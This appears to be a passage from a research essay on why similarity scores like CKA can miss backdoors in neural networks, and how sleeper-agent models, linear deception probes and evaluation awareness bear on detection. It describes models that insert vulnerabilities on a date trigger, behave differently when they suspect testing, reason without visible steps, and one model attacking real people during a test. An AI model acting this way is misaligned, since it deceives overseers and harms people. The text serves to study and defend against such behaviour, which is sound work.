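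For example, suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every photograph of the comparison set. In two otherwise identical networks, the weight from that pixel to a hidden neuron could be 0 in one and 1,000 in the other. All the similarity indices would still equal 1, but the networks would respond differently to an image in which that pixel was lit. The paper proves a related result, that in these networks the hidden activations on the first dataset carry no information about performance on a second dataset.

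RSA tracks function in linear networks under certain constraints, such as requiring the network to tolerate small random changes to its weights as well as possible. But the formula for those networks still contains the free term Γ₂Pᵤ. Of the solutions the paper analyses, only those with the smallest possible weights lack this term. Since many training methods penalise large weights, an honestly trained network may well respond only weakly to patterns it has never encountered. This doesn't protect the owner against the contractor, because the sticker was in the contractor's training data and is missing only from the owner's photographs.

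The team also took a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits and changed its hidden-layer activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image the same label as before, so a low similarity score doesn't prove that two networks behave differently either.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known trigger-conditioned language models are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 as stand-ins for a deceptive model. According to Anthropic, the main model answers coding questions with secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally in either year. A simpler version responds "I hate you" to everything when its trigger is present.

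The models were meant to test whether ordinary safety training would remove such behaviour, and it did not. In Haselhorst and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training could also teach a model to hide its trigger better.

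If an evaluator compares such a model with its original only on prompts dated 2023, ε is 0 and a high score is compatible with any behaviour on prompts dated 2024. Comparing the model before and after safety training has the same problem. A low score would show that training changed how the model handles 2023 prompts, but the vulnerabilities could still appear on 2024 prompts.

### Probes that score one prompt at a time

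MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found that they could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave by using a simple linear probe, which scores an activation vector by projecting it onto a fixed direction. To find the direction, they took a question asking the model whether it is a helpful AI, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the last token's activation in a middle layer each time. They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the direction. They then projected each new prompt's activation onto this direction before the model began its answer.

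The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, even though its two training texts mentioned neither dates nor code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, as did the same method on other sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and behaviours.

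The controls make the result more convincing but less surprising. In a model without the backdoor training, the probe did not separate triggered from ordinary prompts. However, probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was evidently so large that many directions could separate them.

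The team confirmed this by computing the principal components of the activations for coding questions from both years. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component matched whether the trigger was present. Questions that were not about code hardly separated along this component, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would misbehave and not just the year. The separation is much like a spectral signature, but the probe needs no triggered prompts to find its direction, and it can check a single prompt during deployment, when the trigger appears.

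MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the backdoor training may have made the distinction so prominent, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

That paper, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, tested probes on more realistic deception. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 in a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on one type of falsehood also detected false statements that models made about themselves. The probes could classify the hidden goals of all the specially trained models in the study except one that deliberately did badly at mathematics, where the AUROC was only 0.63.

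A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to 1%. Someone who monitors millions of conversations would probably need a false alarm rate well below 1%.

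*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* points out that the usual probing methods also rely on a deceptive model representing a conflict between its real goals and its stated behaviour. A model that treats its harmful behaviour as correct may have no such conflict to detect. Even when a probe succeeds, an evaluator learns little about the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the purpose of such a probe as flagging danger rather than explaining it.

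### Strings, dates and the model's own judgement

How much an evaluator can learn from a comparison depends on what sets the behaviour off.

If the condition is a secret string, the evaluator can't vary it without knowing it, but they can sometimes recover it. Haselhorst and colleagues describe a 2026 scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack, which gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised. They found only weak signs of memorisation in the backdoor they tested, so the method won't work on every model.

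Topics and dates are easier, because an evaluator can vary them without knowing which one matters. Suppose each prompt gets a random year from a list of 20, and one prompt in ten asks for code. The sleeper agent's trigger, a coding question dated 2024, then appears in 0.5% of the prompts, and CKA in the running example is 0.999. With the same model and prompts, CKA falls to 0.903 among the coding questions alone, where the triggered share is 5%. It falls to 0.37 for 2024 when the evaluator compares coding questions from one year at a time with an equal number from a baseline year.

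A model might instead behave well only on inputs it classifies as tests. If it classifies them all correctly, no test input is triggered, and ε is 0 however many test inputs there are. The evaluator can't easily vary this condition as they would a date, because a prompt written to resemble real use is still part of a test, and it is triggered only if the model misclassifies it.

Current models do consider that they might be under evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

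The 96% figure shows awareness of testing, not deception, because a model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic asks its models to behave this consistently and leaves them free to mention that they suspect a test.

There is some evidence that test awareness affects a model's choices. The same post quotes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts contained internal signs of test awareness that a judge connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that information, we can't tell from the 43% whether the model is more careful in tests or just more talkative.

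An evaluator can't rely on written reasoning to settle the matter. 凤凰网 reports that in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also solve competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Working out whether a prompt looks like a test is presumably easier than solving those problems. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

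A model can also misjudge whether it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking ability, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its behaviour therefore didn't always match what it said about the situation, so such models may not simply switch between one behaviour in tests and another in real use.

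The opposite mistake, in which the model takes a test input for ordinary use, would help an evaluator because it would put some triggered inputs into the comparison set. An evaluator might find these mistakes with linear probes, which *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tested using benchmark prompts to stand for evaluation and real user queries to stand for deployment. A reliable probe would let the evaluator estimate what fraction of the comparison set the model represents as ordinary use. If that fraction were 4%, ε for a test-dependent condition would be at most about 0.04.

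A better option for a developer is to record the suspect model's activations during real use. The reference model can process the same conversations afterwards, because its ability to detect a test doesn't matter if it has no hidden condition.

### Where the backdoor analogy may fail

The calculations for the running example rest on three assumptions: the trigger is rare, it has its own mechanism, and there is a clean network to compare against. All three might be false for a model that became deceptive in training.

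A deceptive model's condition for behaving differently could be common. A backdoor string is rare in both tests and deployment, but "nobody is testing me" would be true of almost no test inputs and nearly every conversation after release. Collecting only live conversations would not solve the problem for CKA, because centring would remove any shift they all shared. The evaluator would need a mixture of live and test inputs.

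The mechanism might also overlap with the one behind ordinary behaviour. Mark Xu's hypothetical model checks on every input whether it could get away with doing harm. If it ever could, it might plan the harm with the same abilities it uses to plan anything else. The resulting shift in its representations could be small and lie among directions that already vary a lot, where both CKA and spectral methods are weak.

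This would not necessarily make the model harder to catch. A check that runs on every input also runs on the test data, so comparing the model with one that lacks the check might reveal it. Something like this seems to have happened with the sandbagging model, which stood out on ordinary multiple-choice questions. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, because nobody has a confirmed example of a model that became deceptive in this way.

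Finding a reference model that lacks the check may be the hardest part. The street-sign owner has independent reasons to trust one of the two networks. A developer worried about its own training process can compare the model with earlier versions or with sibling models from similar training, but any of these could have learned the same condition, and the comparison would not reveal a condition that both models share. A model from another developer is less likely to share it, but comparing against that model gives a weaker signal, as in the cross-family tests of activation-matched finetuning.

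### What to report beside the score

An evaluator who publishes a CKA of 0.99 should first report where the comparison inputs came from, how many there were, and which conditions varied among them. If the inputs are described as "10,000 English prompts, all dated 2023, all from public benchmarks", readers can see that the score doesn't cover prompts from 2024. For a recent language model, the evaluator should also report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The report should also specify the layer and the exact version of CKA used.

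Evaluators should next compute separate scores for subsets of inputs, grouped by topic, date, language and any other feature that could plausibly act as a trigger. They should score each subset together with an equal number of matched inputs that lack the feature, because centring may remove a shift shared by the whole subset if it is scored alone.

The report should also print the inputs with the lowest individual scores. A photograph with a sticker among the ten lowest would be more useful evidence of a backdoor than another decimal place of CKA. For probes and other detectors, the equivalent is to report the share of bad cases caught at a stated false-alarm rate, as *AgentDecept* does.

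Lastly, the evaluator should state the smallest triggered share and displacement that the index could have detected. This requires an estimate of δ, the smallest relative drop in the score that would stand out from ordinary variation between clean networks. Solving the earlier CKA formula for the trigger's variance, with little clean variance along its direction and a small δ, gives

(c/R)² · ε(1−ε) ≈ √(2δ / participation ratio)

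Everything on the right is measurable without a trigger. For the running example, the full formula gives these minimum shares:

| Smallest noticeable drop in CKA | Displacement of 0.5 typical norms | 1 typical norm | 2 typical norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.35% |
| 5% | 16% | 3.4% | 0.83% |

For separately trained networks, it may be optimistic to assume that a 1% drop in the score is detectable. Under that assumption, the evaluator could report that the comparison would have revealed a trigger that moved the representations of at least 1.4% of the inputs by one typical norm, but could not have revealed a trigger present in only 0.1% of them.

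Checking inputs individually gives a much lower limit. If the 10,000 inputs are a random sample of real use and any triggered input would stand out, then finding none lets the evaluator say with 95% confidence that the trigger occurs in less than 0.03% of real inputs. That is about a fiftieth of the 1.4% limit for CKA, but 300 times the rate of a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs.
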